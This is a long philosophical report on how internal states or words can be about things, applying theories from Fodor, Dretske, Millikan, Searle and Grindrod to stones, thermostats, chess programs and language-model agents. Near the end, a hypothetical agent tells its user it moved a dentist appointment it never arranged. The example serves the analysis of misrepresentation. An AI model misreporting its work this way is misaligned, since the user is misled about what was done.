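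Eliminativists go further and expect a better theory to replace talk of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* traces the idea to Wilfrid Sellars, who suggested in 1956 that our conception of the mind is a theory we inherit from our culture. Sellars thought the theory correct, but Paul Feyerabend argued that it might be radically false. Churchland, in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), notes that beliefs and desires had replaced sensations as what seemed the main obstacle to materialism.

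Rosenberg (2022), in *How to be an Eliminativist*, sets out the complaint against the inherited theory. The theory predicts well what a few people near us will do in the next few minutes or hours. But it has become no more precise over thousands of years, and it has not improved at predicting what happens in large groups or at distant times.

Churchland's eliminativism is narrower than the name suggests. *Intention Doing Away with Mental Representation* (2014) points out that he speaks freely of representations in the brain and rejects only certain kinds, such as beliefs and desires with sentence-like contents. On this view, a program could have states that are about things without having beliefs.

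Rosenberg rejects content of every kind. His evidence includes "place cells" in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need to form many kinds of new belief. Neuroscientists can tell where a rat is from which of these cells fire, and they can predict its path from related firing patterns. He argues that the firings do everything a belief about location would do, although nothing in them is about a location. Human brains contain the same types of cell, so he concludes that people have no beliefs either.

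Feser (2009), in *Rosenberg responds to his critics*, had already objected to this style of argument. Even if the brain stores nothing in the form of sentences, a brain state could point to an object without making a statement about it. The rat evidence also leaves the main question open, because neuroscientists could trace how one firing leads to another whether or not the firings were about the left-hand path. Similarly, an engineer can trace the voltages in a chess computer without deciding whether they are about a bishop.

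The most common objection to eliminativism is that it refutes itself. An eliminativist asserts that there are no beliefs and offers reasons to accept this, but asserting and accepting both have content. If nothing has content, then the sentence "nothing has content" is meaningless, and nobody can believe it.

Paul and Patricia Churchland reply that this assumes what it should prove. They compare it to an argument that a believer in "vital spirit" might have used against biologists. Anyone without vital spirit is dead, the argument goes, and the dead cannot assert anything, so nobody can truthfully deny that vital spirit exists. The biologist can answer that being alive consists in something else, and an eliminativist can likewise say that meaningful speech consists in something other than expressing beliefs.

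This reply works for someone who expects neuroscientists to find a successor to belief that can still be accurate or inaccurate. It helps Rosenberg less, since he acknowledges that critics make the charge because eliminativists of his kind deny that there are any true assertions. He can still use his opponents' concepts to argue that those concepts fail, but he needs to explain what changes in a reader who is persuaded.

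Eliminativists also have to explain how chess programs came to exist, since they exist only because of what their designers wanted and believed. If eliminativists can do that, their view denies intentionality to programmers as well as to programs and stones, so it doesn't support the claim that people have real thoughts and computers do not.

As a compromise, content pragmatists deny that mental content is real but keep it as a "gloss" on brain processes, which they judge by how well it serves a researcher's explanatory aims. Neander objects that an aim is itself about something. A scientist who aims to explain vision is not aiming to explain how geese fly, and if that difference is real, then some content is real too.

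### Immaterial thinkers

Dualists accept that people have beliefs but deny that people are purely material. Their reason is that people can think of things that do not exist.

Appealing to an immaterial soul does not explain much. If it is mysterious how a piece of brain could be about rain, it is equally mysterious how a soul could be. Thoughts also depend closely on the brain. Rosenberg describes the patient known as HM, who could no longer form many kinds of new belief after his hippocampus was destroyed. A dualist can say that the soul needs a working brain as a pianist needs a piano, but then she must explain how soul and brain affect each other. Most philosophers of mind today accept some form of physicalism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*.

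A dualist holds that a stone has no thoughts and that a computer's hardware cannot produce any by running a program. This does not rule out thinking machines, since an immaterial mind might be joined to a computer as it supposedly is to a body. But a dualist would have trouble explaining how anyone could tell whether a computer had such a mind.

### Aboutness as an extra property

Another way out is to accept that people are purely material but deny that the properties natural science describes fix all their other properties. Boghossian asks why anyone should assume they do. Careful thought about moral concepts shows that two actions cannot differ in moral worth unless they differ in some other way, but he sees no similar result for properties in general, or for aboutness.

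Physicists once tried to explain electricity and magnetism in mechanical terms, but eventually added charge to their list of basic properties. Perhaps aboutness is basic too. Emergentists think that new basic properties of this sort appear only when matter reaches a certain organisation, while panpsychists hold that even the simplest matter has some mental properties. Van Woudenberg (2020), in *Self-Defeat, Inconsistency, and the Debunking of Science*, complains that Rosenberg does not mention these alternatives.

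Charge, however, enters into a few simple laws that hold everywhere. Basic laws of aboutness would apparently have to connect complicated brain states with particular thoughts, such as the thought about Lully and Purcell. It would be surprising if anything so specific were part of the basic structure of the world. Neander classes the view that aboutness is fundamental with dualism, since both take something mental to be fundamental.

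This view's implications for programs depend on the supposed laws, which nobody has stated. A running process might qualify if the laws apply to any system with the right causal organisation, but no present computer does if they apply only to living tissue. A panpsychist might attribute some trace of mind to the particles in a stone without thinking that the stone as a whole has thoughts about anything.

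### Could added content cause anything?

Ava sees dark clouds and picks up her umbrella. Suppose neuroscientists trace her arm's movement back through her nerves to events in her brain, and find that each event is enough to cause the next. If the content of her belief that it will rain is something in addition to these events, what does it contribute? Philosophers call this the exclusion problem, because the physical causes seem to exclude any others. Jaegwon Kim developed it in detail.

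Someone who believes in added content has three answers. She can say that the movement has two sufficient causes, as when two bullets strike a man's heart at once, but this would have to happen every time anyone did anything for a reason. She can say that the content causes nothing, in which case what Ava believed did not cause her to pick up the umbrella, and what people's beliefs are about never causes their reports of those beliefs. Or she can deny that the physical causes were enough. Neuroscientists should then find brain cells that fire when nothing in their physical and chemical condition would make them fire, but they have found none.

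The last answer is even less promising for a conventional computer. Engineers design the circuits so that the present state and the input determine the next state. When the chess program moves its bishop, an extra property could not have changed the result at any step. So if a program had content as an extra property, that content would apparently have no effect.

### Fodor and naturalism

Naturalists accept that thinkers are purely material and have thoughts, and they hold that natural science can describe whatever fixes aboutness. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor predicted that aboutness will not appear on the physicists' final list of basic properties, but he did not conclude that it is unreal. He wrote, in a passage Boghossian quotes, "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else."

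Fodor thought that aboutness was real because psychologists explain what people do by citing the contents of their beliefs and desires, and he wanted to defend these explanations as scientific. *Coping with informational atomism* reports that Quine's dilemma made him acutely aware of how unusual such explanations are, since physicists and biologists do not explain things by ascribing content to them. He also held that a science can have its own laws that can't be reduced to physics, even if everything it describes depends on physical facts. Similarly, economists make generalisations about money, although coins, banknotes and bank records have no interesting physical property in common, and nobody thinks that money is a basic ingredient of the universe.

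A naturalist still has to state, without using words like "means" or "about", a sufficient condition for one thing to be about another. The proposals appeal to causal connections, biological functions, or both, and none has won general agreement. Even philosophers close to the project disagree about how successful it has been. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* describes a conversation in which three philosophers connected with Rutgers University, where Fodor taught, said it was accepted wisdom there that the project had failed. The writer thought the theories had made important progress.

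Neander calls it an "argument from despair" to infer from this record that no such theory is possible. The record is only a weak reason for doubt, because naturalists claim that there is an answer, not that they already have it. A phenomenon can be familiar long before anyone can explain it, as the boiling of water was.

On most naturalist theories, an ordinary stone is about nothing because it does not stand in the required relations to anything. Whether a program stands in those relations depends on the theory. If aboutness consists in carrying information about the world, then no computation could be sufficient for it, a consequence that *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (1997) discusses. On this view, a language-model agent's states might be about a dentist's appointment because of how they are connected to a calendar, but the same computation in different surroundings might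 be about something else, or about nothing.

This gives naturalists a milder version of the problem about causes. If a counter's total is about sheep because sheep walk past it, the fact that it is about sheep makes no difference to what happens inside the counter. *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?* (2015) describes an answer it associates with Fodor: a mental state has its effects through its syntax, its form as a symbol, which reflects the relevant features of its content. A pocket calculator shows how this could work. Its circuits respond only to the form of the stored digits, but engineers arranged them so that the results are correct when we read the digits as numbers.

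A critic can object that the form alone then explains what the system does. But the content may still explain why the system has that form and those rules. The farmer keeps the counter by the gate because its total usually matches the number of sheep, and he would throw it out if it did not.

### Biological naturalism

Searle rejected both dualism and the attempt to explain aboutness as something else. He held that processes in the brain cause thoughts, and that thoughts are features of the brain. Similarly, the behaviour of molecules makes water liquid, and liquidity is a feature of the water. A single neuron doesn't think about rain, just as a single molecule isn't liquid. He called this position biological naturalism. He thought that physical facts determine aboutness, and that our idea of what a physical thing can be like is too narrow.

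Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for thought, any more than simulating a storm makes anything wet. But he allowed that things other than brains could think. Just as engineers have built artificial hearts, they might build an artificial thinker if they could reproduce the causal powers by which brains produce thought, although nobody yet knows what these are. A stone presumably lacks them, and so does a computer whose only relevant feature is the program it runs.

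The comparison with water is less helpful than it seems. Physicists can explain why water has to be liquid when its molecules slide past one another, but Searle gave no similar explanation of why certain events among neurons have to be about rain. Fodor objected in 1980 that a thought's causal connection to a tree might well help to make it a thought about a tree, but that it was hard to see why being made of hydrocarbons should matter.

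John Haugeland argued the point with a thought experiment the same year. In it, someone coats a Chinese speaker's neurons so that they no longer respond to one another's chemical signals. A tiny demon works out which neurons would have responded and stimulates exactly those. The woman still speaks Chinese as before. If meaning depended on the missing chemical powers, Searle would have to say that she no longer means anything by her words, which is hard to believe. He could reply that her behaviour alone does not show what she means, but he would still need to explain why those powers matter and the demon's substitute does not.

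### Aboutness from consciousness

Some philosophers hold that all original aboutness comes from conscious experience, a view known as phenomenal intentionality. Suppose one person sees a red ball and another has a hallucination that feels exactly the same. Both experiences seem to present a red ball, although a ball caused only one of them. Defenders conclude that an experience has its content because of what it is like to have it. They can add that consciousness settles what a thought is about where translation could not, because when Ava thinks about a rabbit, it seems obvious to her that she is not thinking about an undetached rabbit part.

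This view has trouble with states that involve little or no experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of believing that 5 is a prime number, since it is doubtful that having this belief feels like anything. Searle, who combined biological naturalism with a view of this kind, required only that a mental state be available to consciousness. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that even this requirement would exclude many of the unconscious processes that cognitive scientists study.

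Phenomenal intentionality does not solve the original puzzle by itself. If we replace "states that are about things" with "conscious experiences" in the four claims, they still conflict, and defenders of the view have to choose among the same responses. But we would now have to find out whether a program has, or could have, experiences. If the language-model agent has none and never could, then on this view its states are about nothing, however well it manages the calendar. The same is true of the stone, the thermostat and the chess program.

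### Is salt directed at dissolving?

Some metaphysicians reject the assumption, made so far in this report, that ordinary matter shows no sign of being directed at anything. A salt crystal's solubility is a tendency towards dissolving in water, but the crystal may never touch water, so the dissolving may never happen. This looks like Brentano's puzzle about thoughts of things that do not exist.

C. B. Martin and Karl Pfeifer argued in 1986 that the usual marks of intentionality also fit physical dispositions of this kind, and so fail to capture what is special about minds. U. T. Place accepted the marks and concluded a decade later that intentionality is the mark of the dispositional, not of the mental. In a 2003 book, George Molnar defended "physical intentionality" as a real feature of powers such as solubility and charge. If Place and Molnar are right, natural science has been describing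 directedness all along, but directedness is also everywhere. A stone is directed at cracking in a hard frost, and a computer chip at melting in a fire, so physical intentionality does not separate programs from stones.

Chisholm had already offered a way to resist this conclusion. "This weapon, suitably placed, is capable of causing the destruction of Boston" has one of his marks of intentionality, but we can replace it with "If this weapon were suitably placed, then Boston would be destroyed." Likewise, we can say that the salt would dissolve if someone put it in water, and no directedness seems to remain. Martin later showed that such replacements can fail. Suppose a live wire is fitted with a device that cuts the current the instant anything touches it. The wire is live, but it would not give a shock if someone touched it. So a disposition may be more than the truth of an "if" sentence,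 and Chisholm's paraphrase does not settle whether dispositions are directed.

Dispositions differ from thoughts in other ways too. A belief can be wrong, but if someone seals the crystal in plastic and drops it into water, its solubility goes unexercised without the crystal having made a mistake about the water. A disposition is also directed only at what the thing itself would do or undergo. Tom's belief that Cicero denounced Catiline is about something that happened in Rome more than two thousand years ago, and he cannot be disposed to bring that about. His belief may dispose him to say "Cicero" when a teacher asks who denounced Catiline, but that disposition is directed at his saying a word, and we still have to explain what makes the belief about Cicero.

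## What physical relation could make an internal state mean something?

Geologists can work out which way a glacier moved from the scratches it left on a boulder. The ice melted thousands of years ago, and the scratches ran in that direction before there were any geologists. So even a stone can carry information about the distant past, whether or not anyone interprets it. Philosophers call this natural indication. Smoke indicates fire in the same way, and the rings in a tree trunk indicate the tree's age.

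Indication falls short of thought because it cannot be wrong. If a sculptor cut the scratches with a chisel, the scratches indicate nothing about glaciers, although a geologist who sees them may falsely believe that a glacier passed. Naturalists therefore ask what we would have to add to indication to get a state that can be wrong.

### Dretske's definition of information

The American philosopher Fred Dretske made indication precise by defining it in terms of probability. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he says that a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F when two conditions hold:

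- the probability that *s* is F, given *r* and *k*, is 1;
- the probability that *s* is F, given *k* alone, is less than 1.

Here *k* stands for whatever the receiver already knows. If a chess player already knows that a knight is on one of two squares, she learns where it is when she learns that it is not on one of them. The probabilities must reflect a lawful connection, not a coincidence. A thermometer in Ava's room carries information about her room, but not about a neighbour's room that happens to be equally warm, because the thermometer would have shown the same reading if the neighbour's room had been colder.

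Suppose that 97 of every 100 messages an email program marks as spam really are spam, so the probability that a marked message is spam is 0.97. On Dretske's definition, the mark does not carry the information that a message is spam, even when the mark is correct.

Dretske has three reasons for not lowering the requirement to 0.95. First, suppose that 97 of every 100 marked messages are spam and 97 come from abroad. The mark would then carry the information that a message is spam and the information that it is from abroad, but perhaps not that it is spam from abroad, since as few as 94 of the 100 may be both. Second, information could be lost as it was passed on. If another program copies the marks into a list and gets 97 in 100 of them right, an entry on the list may be reliable only about 94 times in 100, although each step met the requirement. Third, information is supposed to give us knowledge,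 and someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red.

If engineers improved the filter until every message it marked was spam, the mark would carry the information that a message is spam, but it would never be wrong. A mark that carries this information therefore cannot be mistaken. But we wanted to say that the original filter's mark means "spam" even though the filter sometimes puts it on a legitimate newsletter.

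Dretske does allow us to ignore some possibilities. A fuel gauge with a broken spring would mislead the driver, but we can assume the spring is intact when we work out what the gauge indicates. A similar assumption does not help with the filter, because newsletters arrive every day and the filter makes its mistakes when nothing is broken. Dretske accepted that false information is not a kind of information, any more than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. He thought information was the raw material of minds, and beliefs needed something more.

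### A cow on a dark night

Many naturalists started from causes instead of strict probabilities. Suppose horses reliably cause a state, H, in Ava's brain. On the simplest causal theory, H is about horses because horses cause it. One night Ava sees a cow in a dark field and takes it for a horse, so the cow causes H as well. If cows on dark nights reliably do this, the theory implies that H means "horse or cow on a dark night", which is true of the cow, and so Ava has made no mistake.

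This is called the disjunction problem, after the "or". It arises for the spam filter too. If we took its mark to mean "spam or a newsletter that looks like spam", the filter would be right every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives a cruder case. A blow to the head might cause the state that normally occurs when someone sees a dog, but that state is not about blows to the head. A causal theory needs a way to separate the causes that fix a state's content from its other causes, without defining the first group as the causes the state is about.

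Dretske first proposed that an internal state gets its meaning during learning. While Ava was learning what horses are, a parent corrected her until her internal state H occurred only when there was a horse. On his view, H is about whatever it carried information about during that period, so later occurrences can be wrong. Fodor replied that learning has no clear end. He also pointed out that if Ava had seen a cow on a dark night during the lessons, it would have caused H, so H never carried the information that a horse was present.

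The first of these objections is weaker for software, because engineers often stop training a spam filter on a known date. The second is just as strong. Even if the training messages included no newsletters that look like spam, the filter would have marked one as spam if it had been included.

Fodor's own solution was to compare how the two connections depend on each other. Cows cause H only because horses do. If Ava had never learned to recognise horses, so that horses didn't cause H, cows in the dark wouldn't cause it either. But if cows stopped causing H, perhaps because Ava bought a torch, horses would still cause it. Fodor called this "asymmetric dependence". H is about horses because the other connections depend on the horse connection, which doesn't depend on them, so a cow can cause H by mistake.

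Robert Cummins objects to Fodor's account in *Covariance II*. Suppose that shrews sometimes cause someone's MOUSE state because they look like mice. Fodor's account requires that if shrews did not cause this state, mice still would. That holds if shrews fail to cause the state because they no longer look like mice. But if they fail because mouse-like looks no longer cause the state, mice would not cause it either. Fodor can answer that we should consider the smaller change, and that giving shrews a different appearance alters less than breaking the link between mouse-like looks and the state. It is less clear how to measure the size of such changes without already assuming that the state is about mice.

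Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has solved the disjunction problem, and *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* said that nobody had.

### Signs that have a job

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan approached error through biology. A heart that fails to pump blood is still a heart, but a defective one. Hearts also make a noise, but a silent heart would not be defective. The difference is that hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and reproduce. Millikan therefore calls pumping the heart's proper function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleological theories, also called teleosemantics, hold that content depends at least partly on functions.

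Having a function is not enough for aboutness, since hearts pump blood but are not about blood. Millikan adds three elements, which honeybees illustrate. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and the angle and length of the dance vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. The dancer is the *producer* of the sign. The watching bees are its *consumers*, because they respond to the dance by flying in a certain direction. The function of their flight is to bring home food, and it succeeds only if there is nectar in the place that corresponds to the dance. This correspondence is the *mapping*. The dance means that there is nectar in that place because nectar has to be there for the consumers to succeed in the way that explains why bees dance.

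If a beekeeper takes away the flowers while the bee is dancing, the other bees fly out and find nothing. The dance was false, but it was still about nectar, because its content depends on what made earlier dances useful. Millikan's theory therefore allows signs to be wrong, even most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that prey animals often react to predators that are not there, since a needless escape is much less harmful than being eaten. An alarm that was false nine times out of ten could still mean that a predator was near, though on Dretske's definition it would not carry that information.

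On this theory, what a state means depends on its consumer, the animal or part of the brain that responds to it. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), David Papineau discusses monkeys that respond to one another's calls. He argues that a call means the circumstance in which the listeners' response would be appropriate to their survival. The same analysis can apply inside one animal, where one part of the brain produces a state and another uses it to guide movement.

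### The frog and the Swampman

A frog shoots out its tongue at small dark things that move past it. These are usually flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter rolls by. The frog seems to have mistaken the pellet for a fly, but it was right if the state in its brain is about small dark moving things, because the pellet is one.

Millikan thinks the content of a state depends on the system that uses it. Catching small dark things helped the frog's ancestors only when those things were food, so on her view the state that triggers the frog's snap is about food, and a frog that snaps at something inedible is mistaken. Neander thinks the content depends on the part of the brain that produces the state. That part responds to size, darkness and movement, so on her view the state is about small dark moving things, and the frog is mistaken only if its visual system malfunctions.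 Fodor thought that evolution could not determine which content the state has. In the ponds where frogs evolved, the same tongue movements caught flies, food and small dark things, so frogs would have left equally many offspring whichever of these the state was about. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* lists this lack of determinate functions as the main objection to such theories.

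The objection is less serious if it applies only to frogs. We have no strong reason to think a frog distinguishes flies from food, and the content of its internal state may simply be vague. But Ava can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is, and a theory that begins with frogs must eventually explain how her beliefs can be so specific. Evolution alone cannot explain this. As *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) points out, some creatures represent things that played no part in their evolutionary history. People, for example, can think about dentist's appointments.

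Another objection comes from a thought experiment that the American philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, molecules there form an exact copy of Davidson, known as Swampman. The copy walks out, greets Davidson's friends and appears to discuss philosophy. It has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on Millikan's theory its parts have no proper functions and it has no thoughts about anything. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of naturalistic colleagues who did not accept teleosemantics, in which this case was the most important reason they gave.

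Millikan's defenders can reply that history matters elsewhere, since even a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery. But this comparison is not decisive, because a banknote's value depends on what other people will accept, whereas the Swampman would avoid traffic and find Davidson's house just as Davidson did. It seems odd that his apparent beliefs should explain none of this behavior.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea offers a milder theory. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes three processes that Shea thinks can give a system functions: natural selection, contributing to an individual's survival, and learning from feedback. The Swampman has undergone none of these when the lightning strikes. But if he drinks because he is thirsty, and drinking keeps him alive, his states begin to acquire functions. *The Concept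 of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends this theory because it loosens the tie to biological evolution, which also makes it easier to apply to machines. The theory does not fully answer the objection, since the Swampman's first thought would still be about nothing.

Software has a close counterpart to the Swampman. Suppose random faults on a blank disk produced the exact numbers that make up a trained language model. The result would answer questions as well as the original, but on any theory that requires a history, its states would be about nothing. An ordinary copy of the model does have such a history, because its numbers result from the original's training. Fodor's theory treats the accidental model and the ordinary copy alike, because asymmetric dependence concerns only how causes are connected now.

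### Dretske's recipe

On Dretske's later theory, a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. He took the capacity for error to be essential to meaning, and Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, quotes his 1988 remark that "the power to misrepresent" defines the notion of interest. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating fuel, so a stuck gauge can be wrong. But people gave the gauge its function. Dretske wanted to know how a state could get such a function without people assigning it, and his answer was learning.

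A young jay eats a foul-tasting butterfly with orange wings and is sick. A state in its brain already responded to butterflies of that kind, but did not influence what the jay ate. After the bad meal, this state makes the jay refuse such butterflies. It gained this control *because* it indicated foul-tasting butterflies, and so it acquired the function of indicating them. As with the farmer's counter, content helps to explain why the system works as it does. If the jay later refuses a harmless butterfly with similar wings, the state has misrepresented that butterfly.

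The disjunction problem partly remains, because we might say that the state has the function of indicating orange wings and that the jay was right. *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990), a dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, concludes that Dretske's theory does not fully explain how natural indication gives rise to the intentionality of beliefs. The advantage of Dretske's theory over the theory of evolved functions is that the relevant history belongs to the individual jay.

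Dretske applied a similar standard to computers. In his lecture *Machines and the mental* (1985), he asked what a machine's symbols mean to the machine itself. Their meaning must help explain what the machine does, so it is not enough that programmers can interpret a stored number as a price.

His essay *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* turns this into a demand on every theory of thought. To understand thought, we need a recipe for making a thinker out of parts that do not already think, though nobody has to be able to carry it out. As a boy, Dretske ruined a pan trying to make fudge by melting fudge. A recipe for thought that mentions somebody's interpretation of the system makes the same mistake of using the product as an ingredient, because an interpretation is already a thought.

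Indication is an acceptable ingredient on this view. *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, explains that Dretske accepts Searle's claim that handling symbols by rules does not produce aboutness, but denies that original aboutness is rare, since even an ordinary compass has some. A compass indicates magnetic north but not where polar bears live, even though they live in the north, because it would point the same way if they all moved. So a compass needle, like a thought, picks out its object under one description and not another. But the example of hearts and kidneys has already shown that this feature can appear where there is no aboutness, and a compass with no function cannot be wrong. If we call what the compass has "original intentionality", we must say that a scratched boulder has it too.

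### The theories applied to the four cases

| Theory | Stone | Thermostat | Chess program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske's information | Indicates the glacier, but cannot be wrong | Indicates its strip's temperature, and usually the room's | Indicates the moves entered | Indicates the text it receives |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | About nothing, if forgeries can be excluded | At most about the strip's own temperature | May be about moves | May be about appointments, through the people who write about them |
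| Millikan's functions | About nothing | About whether the room is cold | About positions in a game | Depends on what its training selected for |
| Dretske's learned functions | About nothing | About nothing of its own | About nothing of its own, unless it learned from play | Depends on what its training selected for |

Fodor's theory has trouble ruling out meaning in stones. Suppose a forger carves scratches on boulders to fool geologists. He does this only because glaciers scratch boulders, and glaciers would still scratch them if there were no forgers. The forged scratches therefore depend asymmetrically on the glacial ones. By Fodor's test, scratches of this kind seem to be about glaciers, and the forged ones seem to misrepresent. Fodor could exclude the case because the dependence runs through the forger's intentions. But many of our own words also depend on other people's intentions,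 so he would need to say which kinds of dependence on intentions his theory allows.

Whether a thermostat can misrepresent a room depends on the theory. Suppose someone holds an ice pack against a thermostat in a warm room, and the heating comes on. On Millikan's theory, the metal strip is the producer and the heater is the consumer. The heater can do its job of making a cold room comfortable only if the room is cold, so the strip has misrepresented the room. On Fodor's theory, the bent strip represents at most its own temperature, and does so correctly. The ice pack and cold air both close the switch by cooling the strip, and neither connection depends on the other, so the strip has not misrepresented the room.

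The thermostat got its function from engineers, so it may have borrowed its content from them too, although Dennett argues that content produced by evolution is borrowed in the same way. Dretske's idea of learned functions distinguishes more clearly between programs. In a hand-written chess program, the programmer decides which number stands for a knight. But some chess programs learn to score positions by playing against themselves. An internal state of such a program may come to influence its moves because of how earlier games turned out, much as the jay's state came to influence what it ate.

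### Is training the right kind of history?

Language models also get their internal organisation from a history of success and failure. *The New Associationism* (2026) describes the standard method, gradient descent. A number called the loss measures how badly the network is doing on the training examples. An algorithm calculates how a small change to each of the network's numerical settings would affect the loss, then moves the settings slightly in the direction that reduces it most, and repeats this many times. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the task is to predict the next piece of a text. Each adjustment makes the piece that actually came next a little more probable.

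*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to natural selection. Toads have their brain states because those states helped their ancestors catch flies, and a network has its settings because they reduced the loss. The comparison is inexact, since mutations are random while the changes in training are aimed at a lower loss. This difference does not seem serious, because dog breeders also choose deliberately and the abilities they breed for still have functions. Gradient descent is in any case closer to learning than to evolution, because it changes one system many times instead of choosing among many systems.

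*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a more general difficulty for teleosemantics, which explains what content a state has once a system already produces and uses states in the right way. The theory was not designed to explain how such a system first arises from one without content. If we say that the first such state arose because another part of the system used it as a sign, we have assumed the organisation we wanted to explain. A neural network begins training with random weights and no part that uses its states as signs, so we need an account of when that use begins. A defender can answer that this use can develop gradually. Early in training, later layers may respond only crudely to earlier ones, and both change together as the loss falls.

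It is harder to say what training selects *for*. Shea counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or strengthen the behaviour. In pre-training, those outcomes are correct predictions about text. If a model predicts that "Paris" will follow "the capital of France is", its training rewarded a match with the next word, not with the facts about France. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. A model could learn to predict texts in that language very well, so predicting text well doesn't seem to require states about anything beyond the text.

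Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that predicting words is the model's immediate function, but argue that the model can acquire further functions that involve the world. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training. People rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and engineers train the first model to produce answers that would rank highly. True answers tend to get more reward, so the model acquires the function of producing true statements, and it misrepresents the world when it produces a false one.

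Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that a few examples in a user's request can set a temporary standard of correctness. If someone gives a model several colour names with their numerical codes and then asks for the code for cyan, the model's answer is right or wrong about a colour. A text-only model may therefore have states about the world while a model trained on pictures lacks them. CLIP, an early program, learned to match many images with captions, but they find nothing in its training that gave it a function involving the world beyond those images.

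Training on human feedback raises the same problem as the frog. The people who rank the answers reward statements they *believe* to be true, and the second model rewards whatever resembles those. Where the raters were right, the true statements were also the ones that convinced them, so it is unclear which property training selected for. A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière can say, as Millikan does about the frog's food, that the raters' approval matters only because it usually goes with truth. But that is why approval matters to the company; within training, it changes the model's settings whether or not the answer is true.

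Grindrod has a different objection. He finds it odd that the additional training should determine whether a model has intentionality, since it was a small part of how the models he discusses were made, and GPT-3, a model from 2020, already wrote impressive text without it. This seems weak as an argument about functions, because a small change can give something a new function. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and is now a toy, but might have stayed a cleaner if its manufacturer had kept refining it for cleaning.

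The objection also fits present agents less well than it fitted GPT-3. Developers now train agents on tasks with tools, where the reward may depend on whether software passes its tests or a simulated calendar ends up in the right state, and not on convincing a rater. Suppose part of a network comes to respond to clashing appointments, and a later part uses this response to choose another day. If that arrangement survived training because it avoided clashes, Millikan, Shea and Dretske all have reason to say that the response is about clashes. But an agent that merely produces a likely sequence of words might pass the same tests, so we would need experiments on the network itself to tell which happened. And if all the training calendars were simulated, it is unclear whether the state is about appointments or only about entries in a calendar.

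### Meaningful words without a mind

Grindrod thinks the output of language models may be meaningful even if none of their internal states is about anything. In his view, people have been asking for a theory of mental content, which explains how a state in someone's head comes to be about rain, when they need a theory of linguistic content, which explains how someone can use the word "rain" to mean rain. Language users can rely on a system of meanings that already exists, so he thinks we should ask whether a model uses that system.

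Grindrod gives two ways it might. One comes from the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished producers and consumers of the practice of using a name. These are different from Millikan's producers and consumers of signs. The people who met Aristotle were producers, because they could recognise him and add what they learned to the common stock of information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of that stock, yet we can still refer to Aristotle. Grindrod argues that a language model also stores and uses such information, though it is only ever a consumer, while people are producers for some names. Evans required a speaker to intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops this requirement.

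His other argument uses Millikan's theory of language, on which words and grammatical forms have proper functions, much as hearts do. People keep copying the word "rain" because the practice benefits both speakers and hearers. A statement's function is to give the hearer a true belief, and it can do so in the normal way only if the world is as the sentence describes. This gives the sentence its truth conditions. A particular use of a word is meaningful because of its place in this line of copies, and the speaker does not need to have any particular mental state at the time.

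An ant that happens to trace the word "rain" in sand has not used the word, because the history of the word does not explain the marks. Grindrod argues that this history does help to explain a language model's choice of "rain", because training made the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people have used the word, and those circumstances reflect what the word is for. He denies that the same is true of a simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before it, since it captures too little of why people use words as they do. This distinction may be hard to draw, since the simple program also repeats "rain" because people have used it, and a photocopier reproduces whole meaningful sentences without using language.

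Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, object that even if Millikan's theory applies, it does not justify attributing mental properties to language models. They describe Grindrod as relying on a mapping between a model's internal states and the world. But his argument relies on a mapping between *sentences* and the world, and he says that models probably fail the conditions for mental content, so they are warning against a conclusion he does not draw. Their objection still limits how much we can learn about software agents from his argument, because an agent's words can be meaningful even if no state inside it means anything.

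Other philosophers deny that language models produce even meaningful words. One reason is that some words are ambiguous: *racket* may be the word for something used in tennis or the word for a loud noise, two words with different origins. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) explains that on a common view, the speaker's intention settles which word she used, so without an intention there may be no fact about which word it was. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that language models cannot have the necessary intentions, and that the history of the words they produce does not make up for this.

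Grindrod replies that other facts may settle the question, including how the conversation continues. If the next sentence mentions a broken string, the racket was for tennis. He admits that words such as "that" are harder, because what they refer to often depends on a gesture or on what the speaker can see. He suggests that intentions may be one of several ways words get their meaning, and that a model's words get theirs another way.

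Suppose the agent writes to its user, "I have moved your appointment to Friday," when it never contacted the dentist. On Grindrod's view, the message is false because the history of English sentences of that form determines when they are true. We can't tell from this whether anything inside the agent misrepresented the appointment. The agent may have a state whose function is to track the day of the appointment, and that state may be wrong, or it may be right even though the message is false. The agent may also have no such state, in which case only the message misrepresented the appointment.

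## Is the meaning in a program only borrowed from people?

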